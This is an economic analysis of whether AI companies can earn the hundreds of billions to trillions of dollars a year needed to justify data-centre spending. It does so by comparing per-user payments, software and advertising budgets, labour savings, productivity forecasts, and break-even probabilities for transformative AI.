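To judge whether customers could pay $568 billion a year for AI, analysts convert the required revenue into a monthly payment per user, a share of existing budgets or an amount of human work. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on assumptions about who pays and how much AI is worth to them.

### Users and prices

JPMorgan converted its $650 billion a year into $34.72 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber. The division is correct, since raising about $54 billion a month at those prices would take 1.56 billion iPhone users or 301 million Netflix subscribers. Tom's Hardware puts the actual numbers at about 1.5 billion and more than 300 million. Its headline omits that the payments are monthly, which makes them $417 and $2,160 a year.

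The $650 billion seems to cover only investors' return, so the payments are too low for the spending JPMorgan modelled. The table applies the bank's method to other revenue requirements.

| Requirement | Dollars a year | Per iPhone user, monthly | Per Netflix subscriber, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2026 alone, restated | 568 billion | $30 | $157 |
| JPMorgan | 650 billion | $35 | $180 |
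| Level spending of $1 trillion a year, restated | 2.84 trillion | $152 | $787 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 3.55 trillion | $190 | $983 |

The last row comes from a model by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, reported in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). He expects nearly $9 trillion of US investment from 2025 through 2032 and requires a 10% return once everything is running. He assumes that about two-thirds of the money buys computing equipment with a six-year life and that half of revenue is left after operating costs. If the rest of the investment lasts 20 years, the capital-charge formula gives $3.5 trillion, close to his $3.55 trillion. A three-year equipment life raises his figure to $5.7 trillion.

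Harris Kupperman, an investor and blogger, calculated how many customers American data centres would need if each paid what Netflix collects from a subscriber, about $130 a year. They would have needed 3.69 billion to bring in the $480 billion he thought they required in 2025, according to Futurism's *Cloud Burn* (2025).

In 2025 the fund manager PIMCO instead estimated revenue from server capacity. It assumed that companies spend $200 billion on servers at $350,000 each, that each server produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and that customers use half the capacity. Typical consumer use works out at about 10,000 tokens per person a day, so those servers could support 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 a month each, those users would bring in $1.2 trillion a year.

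Goldman's baseline puts spending on computing hardware at $494 billion in 2026. On PIMCO's assumptions, that would serve 12 billion people, about 50% more than the world's population. Most of the new capacity must therefore be for something other than people chatting at 2025 rates, such as training models or running agents, which work through long tasks and use far more tokens. PIMCO expected automated users to make up a large part of demand if half the world didn't sign up.

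An average payment per person poorly describes how AI companies earn money. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, 50 million of them pay $20 a month, and employers pay $1,500 a month for each of two million programmers. The subscribers bring in $12 billion a year and the employers $36 billion. The average is $4 a month per user, but nobody pays that amount, and three-quarters of the revenue comes from employers paying for 0.2% of the users. OpenAI already earns about half its revenue from businesses, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue that way. JPMorgan's strategists also expected companies and institutions to pay most of the bill.

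An ordinary iPhone owner may pay nothing directly for AI while an employer pays thousands of dollars for the AI that person uses at work, so asking whether the owner would pay $35 a month is the wrong test.

### Shares of existing budgets

Businesses already have software and advertising budgets that could go to AI. In late 2025, Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $6.1 trillion on IT in 2026, including about $1.4 trillion on software. WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, forecast about $1.2 trillion of advertising for the same year.

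| Budget | Size | $568 billion as a share | $2.84 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.2 trillion | 47% | 237% |
| Software | $1.4 trillion | 41% | 203% |
| All IT | $6.1 trillion | 9% | 47% |

The IT total makes the requirement look easier to meet than it is, because it includes phones, telecom services and the servers that AI revenue has to pay for. Software is a better comparison. If companies keep investing $1 trillion a year, AI revenue would eventually have to be twice what the world now spends on software.

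AI sellers could take some of that revenue from existing suppliers. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a year per employee for customer-service software and replaces it with an AI product that costs $1,200. The customer's spending rises by only $200 per employee, but a new company such as Anthropic could put the whole $1,200 towards its costs. If Microsoft sold both products, it would have only $200 more to pay for servers. Google faces the same problem when ads next to AI answers replace ads next to search results.

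Revenue taken from other suppliers can justify one company's data centres, but it adds less for the hyperscalers as a group because they already sell much of the software and advertising that AI could replace. Bain's 2025 calculation relied partly on such a transfer, with companies moving spending from their own IT departments to the cloud.

About 60% of firms expect to expand their AI budgets significantly, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management says it is an open question how much of this will be additional spending. It puts large firms' software spending at roughly $1,000–3,500 per employee a year, based on a 2023 report. If American employers paid half of the $568 billion, that would come to about $1,790 for each of the country's 159 million payroll jobs. Employers would be adding an expense within the range of large firms' software spending for every worker, including cooks and drivers.

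Employers pay far more for labour than for software. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, AI that saves 5% of the worker's time is worth $5,000 a year, more than a large firm spends on all of that person's software. Forecasts of very large AI revenue therefore usually assume that some of the money now spent on wages will go to AI.

### Work replaced or assisted

The third conversion has two steps:

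Wage savings needed = required revenue / share of the savings that AI sellers keep

Job-equivalents = wage savings needed / yearly cost of one job

A job-equivalent is the work an employer would otherwise pay one full-time worker to do for a year. Suppose required revenue is $2.5 trillion a year and each worker costs $100,000 a year. If AI sellers keep all the savings on labor, AI has to do 25 million job-equivalents of work. If they keep a tenth, AI has to replace $25 trillion of labor a year, which is 250 million job-equivalents and more than a fifth of world GDP.

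The $2.5 trillion version comes from *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, published in September 2026 by Marin Ivezic, who writes about technology and security. His summary gives both 25 million and 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the AI firms keep. The larger number spread more widely. Blake (2026), in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*, mentions only the 250 million, and the full headline of Collins (2026), *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, presents replacing 250 million jobs as the only solution.

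Collins also links the $2.5 trillion to the $1.5 trillion that AI infrastructure has cost so far. At $2.5 trillion a year, AI companies would take in more than that cost within eight months. Under the assumptions of the $100 billion example, $1.5 trillion of past spending requires about $850 billion a year from end customers. Blake describes the $2.5 trillion as the revenue needed to sustain the current pace of construction, which makes more sense. End customers would need to pay $2.5 trillion a year if companies kept spending about $880 billion a year.

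The table shows how the share changes the number of job-equivalents, in millions, at $100,000 per job.

| Required revenue | Sellers keep all | Sellers keep half | Sellers keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $568 billion | 5.7 | 11 | 57 |
| $2.5 trillion | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| $2.84 trillion | 28 | 57 | 284 |
| $3.55 trillion | 36 | 71 | 355 |

Cahn's $1.5 trillion of lifetime revenue is $300 billion a year when spread over five years. That is equivalent to three million jobs if sellers capture the full value of the work.

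Comparing these numbers with the 159 million jobs on American payrolls is misleading, because AI companies sell to the whole world. The $100,000 is also closer to the cost of an American professional than to that of an average worker elsewhere. At $20,000 per job, the 25 million jobs would become 125 million.

Job-equivalents measure an amount of work, not the number of people laid off. If AI saves a tenth of the time of 250 million people, it does the work of 25 million jobs, but all 250 million people could still be employed. Their employers might use the saved time to produce more, and could then pay for the AI out of higher sales while saving nothing on wages. Some AI revenue has little to do with labour, such as subscriptions people buy for fun or payments that used to go to another software company.

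Saving time also doesn't automatically save money. If AI saves a nurse half an hour a day, the hospital still pays the same wages. It gains money to pay for the AI only if it treats more patients, cuts overtime or hires fewer nurses later. McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimates that AI agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030, but says that achieving this may depend mainly on how organisations redesign their work.

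### How much of the value sellers keep

Competition largely determines what share of the savings the seller keeps. Suppose a coding tool saves an employer $20,000 worth of a programmer's time each year. A company with the only such tool could charge almost $20,000. If several companies sell tools that are about as good, the price will fall towards the cost of providing them. At $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, the seller keeps 12% of the savings.

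The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. That share is too low to use here, because he counted only profit above a normal return, and AI sellers' revenue also has to cover computing, salaries and the normal return. But his estimate makes it hard to believe that sellers will keep all the value AI creates.

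Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to Americans than they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools were free or nearly free. Even if companies could charge each American what the tools were worth to them, the extra $172 billion would cover less than a third of the $568 billion.

McKinsey's latest estimate for work is larger, at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that this is the value in tasks where AI would be cheaper than labour, after including the cost of having people check and correct its output. The estimate covers 831 occupations but leaves out spending on training and reorganisation. McKinsey counted tasks within jobs and did not conclude that AI could take over whole jobs.

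The match with Ivezic's $2.5 trillion is a coincidence, since McKinsey published its analysis later and measured value to the economy, not required revenue. McKinsey estimates that it would take about $760 billion a year in profit to justify $7 trillion of infrastructure investment by 2030. That is 30% of the value McKinsey found, but McKinsey doesn't estimate how companies, workers and customers will divide the gains.

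How much AI sellers could earn depends heavily on whether the $2.52 trillion is measured before or after users pay for the AI. If it is measured before, sellers who keep half would earn $1.26 trillion. If it is measured after, McKinsey's model must include at least $2.8 trillion a year of AI costs, because raising those costs by 30% reduces the value by $850 billion, and a 30% price rise can't cost users more than 30% of what they were paying. Some of those costs may be wages for the people who check the work.

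The World Economic Forum (2026) gives a larger estimate, that AI can affect $4.5 trillion of American labour. This figure covers what AI could technically do, and the article warns that turning it into measurable results takes a great deal of effort. If AI sellers received a tenth of the $4.5 trillion, they would earn $450 billion.

PIMCO calculates that for American employers to pay AI companies $1.2 trillion a year entirely out of savings on wages, labour's share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points. It fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, when outsourcing shrank American manufacturing. PIMCO assumes that AI companies keep all the savings. If they kept half and their customers kept the rest as profit, labour's share would have to fall by eight points. PIMCO thought it more likely that investors were counting on new ideas and products as well as cheaper labour.

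### Morgan Stanley's $812 billion

Morgan Stanley expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, 李 reports. The bank based this estimate on how quickly companies adopted public cloud computing, and thinks AI may spread faster because customers don't have to move their computer systems first. It says the sum is about 4% of a knowledge-work market worth $20–30 trillion, but that share assumes the low end of the range, and at the high end it would be 2.7%.

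The 4% share of spending understates how much work AI would do. If the market consists mostly of wages and AI sellers keep a fifth of the savings, $812 billion of revenue requires $4.1 trillion of savings, or 20% of a $20 trillion market.

If businesses did spend $812 billion, AI companies would be close to the $927 billion they need from end customers that year. About $359 billion of that is for the equipment that Goldman's six companies bought from 2023 to 2025, and the other $568 billion is for worldwide investment in 2026. Consumers could supply the remaining $115 billion. But end-customer revenue is now $108–216 billion a year. It would have to grow roughly four- to eightfold within about a year, and the cloud comparison gives little reason to expect that.

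### Falling prices

Revenue is price times volume, and AI prices are falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If customers kept buying the same quality of AI, their usage would have to grow 13-fold a year, or 24% a month, to keep revenue level, and 26-fold a year to double it.

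Some prices have fallen even faster. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. At the later price, a company would pay about $1,300 for the number of questions that used to cost it $1 million.

Spending need not fall this far if customers move to better models. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million a year for AI that summarises documents. A year later, it could get the same summaries for about $77,000. If it instead buys a newer model that can also draft contracts, at the same price per document as before, its bill is still $1 million. The 13-fold fall is in the price of a fixed capability, while the average price customers pay can fall much less.

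Data centre owners depend on the price of an hour of computing, which can rise while the price of an answer falls. At Epoch's rate, the price of a given capability would have fallen by about two-thirds between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same months, the contract price of renting an H100 rose almost 40%. Better software and smaller models let each chip produce more answers an hour, and customers bought enough extra or better AI to push rents up. The higher rents are good evidence that demand has kept up with falling prices so far, although chips were also in short supply.

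Cheaper AI also tends to reduce the share of saved labor costs that sellers keep. If AI does a $10 task for $1, the seller gets 10% of what the worker would have cost. A year later, at Epoch's rate of price decline, the task would cost about eight cents and the seller would get less than 1%. AI would then have to do 13 times as many of these tasks to bring in the same revenue. Holding the share at 10% for five years therefore means assuming either that sellers move to more valuable work or that prices fall more slowly than they have recently.

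### Adopters and what they spend

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees in the third quarter used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

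Other surveys give much higher figures. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. A count of all businesses gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, while surveys of organisations often include a higher share of large ones.

None of these percentages measures how much anyone pays. If Gallup's 16% applies to all 159 million payroll jobs, about 25 million Americans use AI at work every day. At $20 a month each, their employers would pay $6 billion a year. To supply half of the $568 billion, employers would have to pay about $930 a month for each of the same workers, almost 50 times as much.

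Higher spending per customer has recently added more to revenue than new customers have. Earlier in 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management put the share of American firms using AI at 17%, and that share has since risen by about half. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose ninefold between the end of 2025 and the end of October. Some of that growth came from customers abroad or customers won from rival suppliers, but much of it must have come from customers who already used AI and began to use much more of it.

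Surveys of AI's effect on profit are less encouraging, which matters because customers that see no benefit will eventually cut their spending. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Morgan Stanley's figures look better, with about 25% of S&P 500 companies able to put a number on the benefits in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier.

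However, AI can be worth paying for without raising profits. Suppose every insurer uses AI to process claims for $10 less, and competition forces them all to cut their prices by the same amount. Their profits don't change, but an insurer that gave up AI would have higher costs than its rivals. Each insurer would therefore keep paying for AI, even though it would tell McKinsey that AI had not raised its profit.

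## Whether ordinary productivity gains could cover the cost

For Goldman Sachs's June 2024 report *Gen AI*, Nathan and Grimberg (2024) interviewed sceptics and optimists about whether AI could earn back the roughly $1 trillion of capex that the bank expected companies to spend over several years. Companies now spend that much in a single year.

The best-known sceptic was Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, who asked "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He argued that AI cost too much for the simple work it could do and couldn't do the complex work that would justify the cost, though he didn't calculate a required revenue. He said the internet had been cheap from the start, letting Amazon undercut Barnes & Noble by not running shops, whereas AI replaced low-paid work with very expensive machines. At Goldman, AI could update the historical data in analysts' company models faster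 than people could, but at six times the cost.

Covello also doubted that costs would fall much, because Nvidia had no serious competitor. Kash Rangan, who covered software companies for the bank, replied that computing costs had always fallen. A Sun Microsystems server cost $64,000 in 1997, and within three years companies could match it for a fiftieth of the price.

Rangan was right about the price of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, which is a 50-fold drop in about a year and a half. If Goldman's data updates had followed that trend, they would have cost less than half as much as manual work within a year. But Covello was right that Nvidia would keep its pricing power, since its gross margin is still about 75%.

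### Acemoglu's 0.9% and Briggs's 6.1%

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated how much AI would add to the American economy in ten years. He started with a study that found AI could transform about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. A second study suggested that only 23% of those would be cheap enough to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In two experiments with AI assistants, labour savings averaged 27%.

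Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.24%. Acemoglu's result is a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity (output from the same labour and capital), which implies that wages make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks. He lowered the gain to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn. Companies would also invest more in equipment, which raises the effect on GDP to 0.9%.

Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist who later estimated global AI investment, assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks. He expected it to raise productivity by 9.2% and GDP by 6.1% by 2034. He also broke down the gap between his productivity estimate and Acemoglu's, in percentage points.

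| Reason for the difference | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do | 0.3 |
| Whether those tasks are cheap enough to automate | 4.3 |
| Savings on each task | 0.9 |
| Extra output from workers who keep their jobs | 0.8 |
| Displaced workers' new jobs, and new kinds of task | 2.4 |
| Total | 8.7 |

The two economists almost agree about which tasks AI could do. Half the gap between their estimates comes from disagreement about how many of those tasks are worth paying to automate. Acemoglu's evidence for his figure of 23% was weak because it came from research on computer vision. Computer vision often needs cameras and custom software at each site, while an office worker can use a language model through a web browser.

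Briggs's other large addition, for new kinds of work, is harder to judge. He cited research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of American workers have occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu replied that new kinds of work are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies people choose to develop.

### The gains in dollars

Goldman Sachs estimates that $581 billion of AI investment is 1.8% of American GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Required revenue is a worldwide figure, so the table also shows the same percentages of a world economy of about $120 trillion. Poorer countries have fewer office jobs, so their gains would probably be smaller.

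| | Acemoglu | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| GDP gain after ten years | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| United States, per year | $290 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| World, per year | $1.1 trillion | $7.3 trillion |
| World, yearly average for 2027–2031 | $540 billion | $3.7 trillion |

The last row covers the five years in which equipment bought in 2026 has to pay for itself, assuming that the gain builds up evenly from 2024 to 2034. Under the assumptions of the $100 billion example, that equipment must bring in $568 billion a year from end customers, which is slightly more than all of Acemoglu's estimated gain and about 16% of Briggs's.

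If companies keep spending $1 trillion a year, required AI revenue reaches $2.84 trillion a year by 2031. That would be 55% of the productivity gain Briggs estimates, about $5.1 trillion a year by then.

### Why a GDP gain is not AI revenue

These percentages give only a rough sense of scale, because AI revenue and GDP can each rise without the other. If an insurer replaces $100 of ordinary software with $100 of AI that does the same job, AI companies gain $100 of revenue but the economy produces nothing extra. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) describes Goldman research on this effect, in which companies facing large AI bills cut other technology spending.

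If an accountant uses a free chatbot to finish a job in half the time and takes on more clients, GDP rises but the chatbot's owner receives nothing.

Replacing workers with AI can raise total output or leave it unchanged. If a company pays $90 for AI to do work that cost $100 in wages, AI revenue is $90 in both cases. Total output grows by what the worker produces in a new, equally productive job, but it doesn't grow if the worker stays unemployed, even though the company saves $10. A small GDP gain therefore doesn't strictly limit AI revenue.

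Labour savings are closer to what employers might pay for. Briggs puts labour's share of output at 62%, or about $20 trillion a year in the United States. The 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate would account for about $920 billion of that, and saving 27% of that amount would be worth about $250 billion. The 25% of tasks in Briggs's estimate would account for $5 trillion. If AI sellers received a tenth of that, they would earn $500 billion a year from American employers alone.

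Spending on data centres counts towards GDP as investment when companies build them, whether or not anyone later uses them, but suppliers' sales are a poor guide to how much it adds. Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* quotes a note in which the bank found that the yearly revenue of listed companies supplying the AI build-out rose by more than $340 billion between 2022 and the end of 2024, while real AI-related investment in the US GDP accounts rose by only $42 billion. Much of the difference came from higher prices and foreign sales.

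### The $8 trillion estimate

In October 2025, Briggs and his colleagues compared AI's benefits with its cost more directly. In a note quoted in *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025), they estimated that AI would bring American companies $8 trillion of extra capital income, with a plausible range of $5–19 trillion. Capital income goes to the owners of businesses and equipment rather than to workers. The $8 trillion is a present value, so Goldman has already discounted the future income.

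Business Insider's *The AI boom isn't a bubble* adds that the economy would gain $20 trillion in total and that labour productivity would rise by 15% over ten years. 金融界 specifies that the $20 trillion is also a present value, so 40% of the gain would go to capital.

The estimate depends heavily on how many years of income Goldman counted and what discount rate it used. investingLive (2025) gives the horizon as 10 to 15 years. None of these accounts includes the discount rate, but the other inputs narrow the range of plausible rates. In a $30 trillion economy, a 15% gain is $4.5 trillion a year, of which capital would receive $1.8 trillion. The table shows the present value of that income in trillions of dollars, assuming it rises evenly over ten years and then stays level.

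| Income counted for | 5% discount rate | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.1 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 15 years | 11.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Forever | 29 | 12 | 6.9 |

A 10% discount rate over 15 years gives a figure very close to Goldman's $8 trillion. A discount rate of about 3% over ten years would give the same figure, but 3% is far too low for such a risky forecast.

Goldman argued that $8 trillion far exceeded the investment needed to earn it. By the end of 2026, AI investment since 2022 will total $1.8 trillion worldwide, less than a quarter of the estimate. The bank's later baseline of $7.6 trillion for 2026–2031 isn't directly comparable with the $8 trillion, because it covers global spending before discounting, while the $8 trillion covers American income after discounting. Discounted at 10%, the $7.6 trillion is worth about $5.6 trillion today, and the American part is about $3.2 trillion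 if the country's share stays at its 2026 level of 58%.

However, this compares up to 15 years of income with six years of spending. Companies would have to keep replacing chips after 2031 to sustain the income. If worldwide spending stayed at $1.6 trillion a year through 2040, the present value of the American share would double to about $6.4 trillion. AI investors would then need 80% of the extra capital income, but every American company would have a claim on it. For example, a factory that uses AI to produce more would need some of that income as a return on its new machines.

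Sales abroad could help fill that gap. Goldman's $8 trillion estimate leaves out cross-border profits (investingLive, 2025), which could be substantial because American data centres serve foreign customers.

Goldman also reassured readers in October 2025 that AI investment was below 1% of American GDP, compared with 2–5% at the peak of earlier technology booms. Briggs now expects it to reach 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Spending would then be within the range of those earlier peaks rather than well below it.

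Briggs's team was more cautious about who would profit, and like Cahn it pointed to the railways. Later entrants in railways and telecoms often did better than the first builders because they bought the assets cheaply after an overbuild.

### What investors have already paid for

A month later, two other Goldman analysts, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, compared the $8 trillion with the rise in the market value of AI-related companies. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* that these companies had gained more than $19 trillion since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Chip companies and the private model developers alone had gained more than $8 trillion.

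Wilson and Chang asked whether AI could justify the companies' share prices. This is a harder test than whether the benefits could justify the capex, which they didn't dispute. If a company spends $100 on a data centre that produces income worth $120, the project adds $20 of value. If the company's market value rises by $60, the data centre has still paid off, but anyone who bought the shares at the new price has overpaid.

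They suggested two mistakes that could lead investors to overpay. Investors may value each company as though it will win, although chip designers, model developers and cloud companies can't all capture the same profits. They may also assume that high early profits will last, even though competition usually reduces them.

By July 2026 the gap had grown. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) puts the gain in market value at about $27 trillion and the present value of AI's capital income at about $9 trillion. If capital still receives 40% of the total benefit, that benefit is worth about $22.5 trillion, which would fall short of the $27 trillion even if companies kept all of it and workers got nothing.

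Some of the $27 trillion has nothing to do with AI, because Amazon's shops and Google's search engine have also grown since 2022. AI-related companies also earn profits abroad. But shareholders receive only what is left after a company pays for its data centres, so not all of the $9 trillion would reach them.

Zhao (2025) explains in *Is the market overestimating AI?* that the $9 trillion figure is also based on the assumptions that profits keep a stable share of national income and that AI doesn't permanently displace workers. If AI shifted a lot of income from wages to profits, shareholders could gain much more. Wilson and Chang think the gap can still be closed, but only with increasingly optimistic assumptions. They also warn that the investment boom itself produces many of today's profits. Nvidia's earnings, for example, would fall if the hyperscalers cut their capex, even if people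 used AI more than ever.

### Covello's view in 2026

In an April 2026 report and a podcast, Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), Covello said he had underestimated how quickly consumers would adopt AI and that the technology had made "incredible progress". He had predicted that the hyperscalers would cut capex if their shares lagged the market for long. Their shares lagged, but they raised capex anyway, which he attributes to fear of missing out.

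He is at least as doubtful about the economics as he was in 2024. Most consumers use free versions, so the revenue has to come from businesses, and he thinks many of them lose more on AI now than they did two years ago. He also considers it unprecedented for chip companies to thrive while their customers struggle, because in earlier cycles chip makers did well when their customers did.

This second claim is too strong. The hyperscalers remain very profitable, and Sheridan's team at the same bank thinks this is true even of their existing AI equipment. Anthropic nearly broke even in the third quarter. OpenAI, which has much larger losses, fits Covello's description better.

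One part of Sheridan's 2024 case for optimism now looks weaker. He said then that cloud companies were spending a little over 30% of their cloud revenue on capex, in line with earlier technology booms. In Shipp and Beale's model of an average hyperscaler, the figure for 2026 is 104%.

George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, is much more hopeful about AI than Covello but agrees that the cost is hard to recover. He expects $7–8 trillion of spending. He finds that even the combined existing profits AI companies could take from other businesses wouldn't provide a sufficient return, so AI would have to create new economic activity.

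A rough check supports him on the first point. Spending $7.6 trillion evenly over six years would eventually require about $3.6 trillion a year from end customers. The world's advertising and software budgets total about $2.6 trillion. Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) adds about $440 billion of American transport business that self-driving vehicles could disrupt. Even if AI companies captured all of this spending, they would still be more than $500 billion short.

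But Lee's sum leaves out wages, which are much larger than any of these markets. Goldman's economists expect AI to eventually displace 6–7% of American workers, or about 11 million jobs, Fortune (2026) reports. At $100,000 per job, that work costs employers $1.1 trillion a year. If AI sellers kept half of that, they would earn $550 billion a year without inventing any new product. The effect is far smaller so far, as Goldman estimates that AI reduces American employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month, which after a year amounts to about $19 billion in annual wages.

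### The study of failed pilots

Covello's most quoted evidence is a 2025 MIT study. According to *FOMO has proven a stronger incentive than poor stock performance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the study found that 95% of organisations were getting no return on their AI pilots, despite $30–40 billion of business investment in generative AI.

A pilot is a small trial, and companies run trials because they expect many to fail. The percentage also counts organisations instead of dollars. Suppose 20 companies each spend $1 million on pilots, 19 get nothing and one saves $10 million a year. The failure rate is 95%, but the group recovers its $20 million in two years.

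The McKinsey and Morgan Stanley figures are less bleak, with a quarter or more of companies reporting a measurable benefit. Those shares are still low enough to support Covello's general point that most businesses can't yet show a profit from AI, but they don't support a 95% failure rate for AI as companies use it in 2026. Lee dates the takeoff of AI coding agents to the end of 2025, after the study with the 95% figure came out.

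Covello also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY, in which 99% of companies reported losses from AI-related risks, averaging $4.4 million each. This figure leaves out any benefits, so it can't show whether AI was worth the money overall. Another of his sources estimates that poor AI-generated work costs an organisation with 10,000 employees more than $9 million a year. That is about $900 per employee, less than the $1,000 AI would be worth if it saved 1% of the time of a worker paid $100,000.

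Covello takes rising IT budgets as a sign that AI hasn't cut costs. Gartner's total for worldwide IT spending was $5 trillion in 2024 and has grown by more than a fifth since. But that total includes the hyperscalers' own servers, so it would rise during a data centre boom even if every AI customer were saving money.

### The 2024 assumptions in late 2026

In 2024 Covello said that AI often produced nonsense when asked for a basic summary, and that he doubted it would ever reason well enough to replace much human work. Acemoglu expected few, if any, transformative changes within ten years. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

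Covello has changed his mind about the technology. In August he said AI could be one of the most transformative technologies of our lifetime, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026). He wrote in his 2026 report that model capability is "not what's holding back" successful business uses. He now blames disorganised company data and the habit of using expensive models for simple jobs. A retailer's AI assistant can't recommend a product sensibly if the stock and customer records are in databases that don't connect.

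Acemoglu's formula also gives a much larger gain with newer inputs. Suppose that all the exposed tasks are worth automating, instead of 23% of them, because AI has become so much cheaper. Suppose too that the saving is 36%, the average Briggs gives for the full set of studies available in 2024. The productivity gain then rises from 0.53% to about 3.1%. If the GDP gain rises in the same proportion, it reaches about 5.2%, close to Briggs's 6.1%, without counting any new kinds of work.

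That is the most these two changes could add, because cheap AI alone doesn't make every exposed task worth automating. Companies still have to reorganise their work, and Acemoglu expected small firms to be slow to do so. If the 5.2% gain arrived by 2034 and the whole world gained as much, AI revenue would have to equal about 18% of the average gain in 2027–2031 to pay for the equipment bought in 2026. With spending of $1 trillion a year, it would have to equal about 65% of the gain in 2031. The first share is plausible, but the second would be hard to reach if AI companies compete on price, unless much of their revenue came from replacing other software and advertising.

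## Whether the required revenue implies an expectation of transformative AI

If companies keep spending $1 trillion a year, ordinary productivity gains may not bring in enough revenue to pay for it. Some observers argue that if those gains fall short, a company that expects to recover its spending must give transformative AI some probability.

### A calculation with two outcomes

Suppose AI turns out to be either ordinary or transformative. Let R be the required revenue, R0 the revenue with ordinary AI, RT the revenue with transformative AI, and p the probability that AI is transformative.

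Expected revenue = (1 − p) × R0 + p × RT

The spending breaks even on average when expected revenue equals R. Solving for p gives:

p = (R − R0) / (RT − R0)

Bain's 2025 report put the required revenue at $2 trillion a year, of which Bain could identify $1.2 trillion. If transformative AI would bring in $10 trillion a year, p is 0.8 / 8.8, or about 9%. The table shows other cases.

| R | R0 | p if RT is $10 trillion | p if RT is $50 trillion |
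|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 9% | 1.6% |
| $2 trillion | $2 trillion | 0% | 0% |
| $2.84 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 25% | 5% |
| $6 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 55% | 10% |
| $6 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 40% | 6% |

In the third row, companies keep spending $1 trillion a year and AI sellers receive a tenth of the gain Briggs expects in 2031. If sellers received a little over half of that gain, p would be zero. The last two rows use the $6 trillion requirement from Bain's 2026 report. The $3.3 trillion is the top of Bain's range for existing uses plus its estimates for advertising, self-driving vehicles and robots.

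The answer depends mostly on R0 and RT, but the published calculations estimate only R. Even Bain's $1.2 trillion was money companies could free up, not a forecast of what they would pay for AI.

RT is the harder figure to estimate. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts worldwide wages at about $50 trillion a year, so the last column shows the case where AI companies collect as much as all the world's workers now earn. SpaceX told prospective shareholders that its AI markets were worth $26.5 trillion, but $22.7 trillion of this is an estimate of the entire digital economy, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

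AI could also transform the economy without making its sellers rich. If competition held RT to $3 trillion, p in the first row would rise from 9% to 44%. If RT were $1.5 trillion, the spending would not pay off even if transformative AI were certain.

Two companies with different beliefs about transformative AI can also make the same purchase. If R is $2.84 trillion and RT is $10 trillion, a company that puts the chance of transformative AI at 20% needs to expect only $1.05 trillion from ordinary AI, while one that rules it out needs to expect the full $2.84 trillion.

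The formula also assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as the equipment is running. If it instead arrives at the start of the fourth year of the equipment's five-year life, the break-even probability in the first row rises from 9% to 23%, because ordinary AI falls short by $4 trillion over all five years while transformative AI adds $17.6 trillion in only the last two.

### What Cahn and Briggs assume

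Cahn's estimate of required revenue doesn't depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In his 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, he called it a "delusion" to believe that AGI was coming tomorrow and that everyone therefore had to stockpile GPUs.

In 2025 Cahn drew the inference himself, though only about plans for the coming decade. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were investing mainly to sell existing AI more widely, but that only the pursuit of AGI could explain the spending of Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. This surprised him because he believed progress had slowed and leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts. AI's results in 2026 have made that view of progress outdated.

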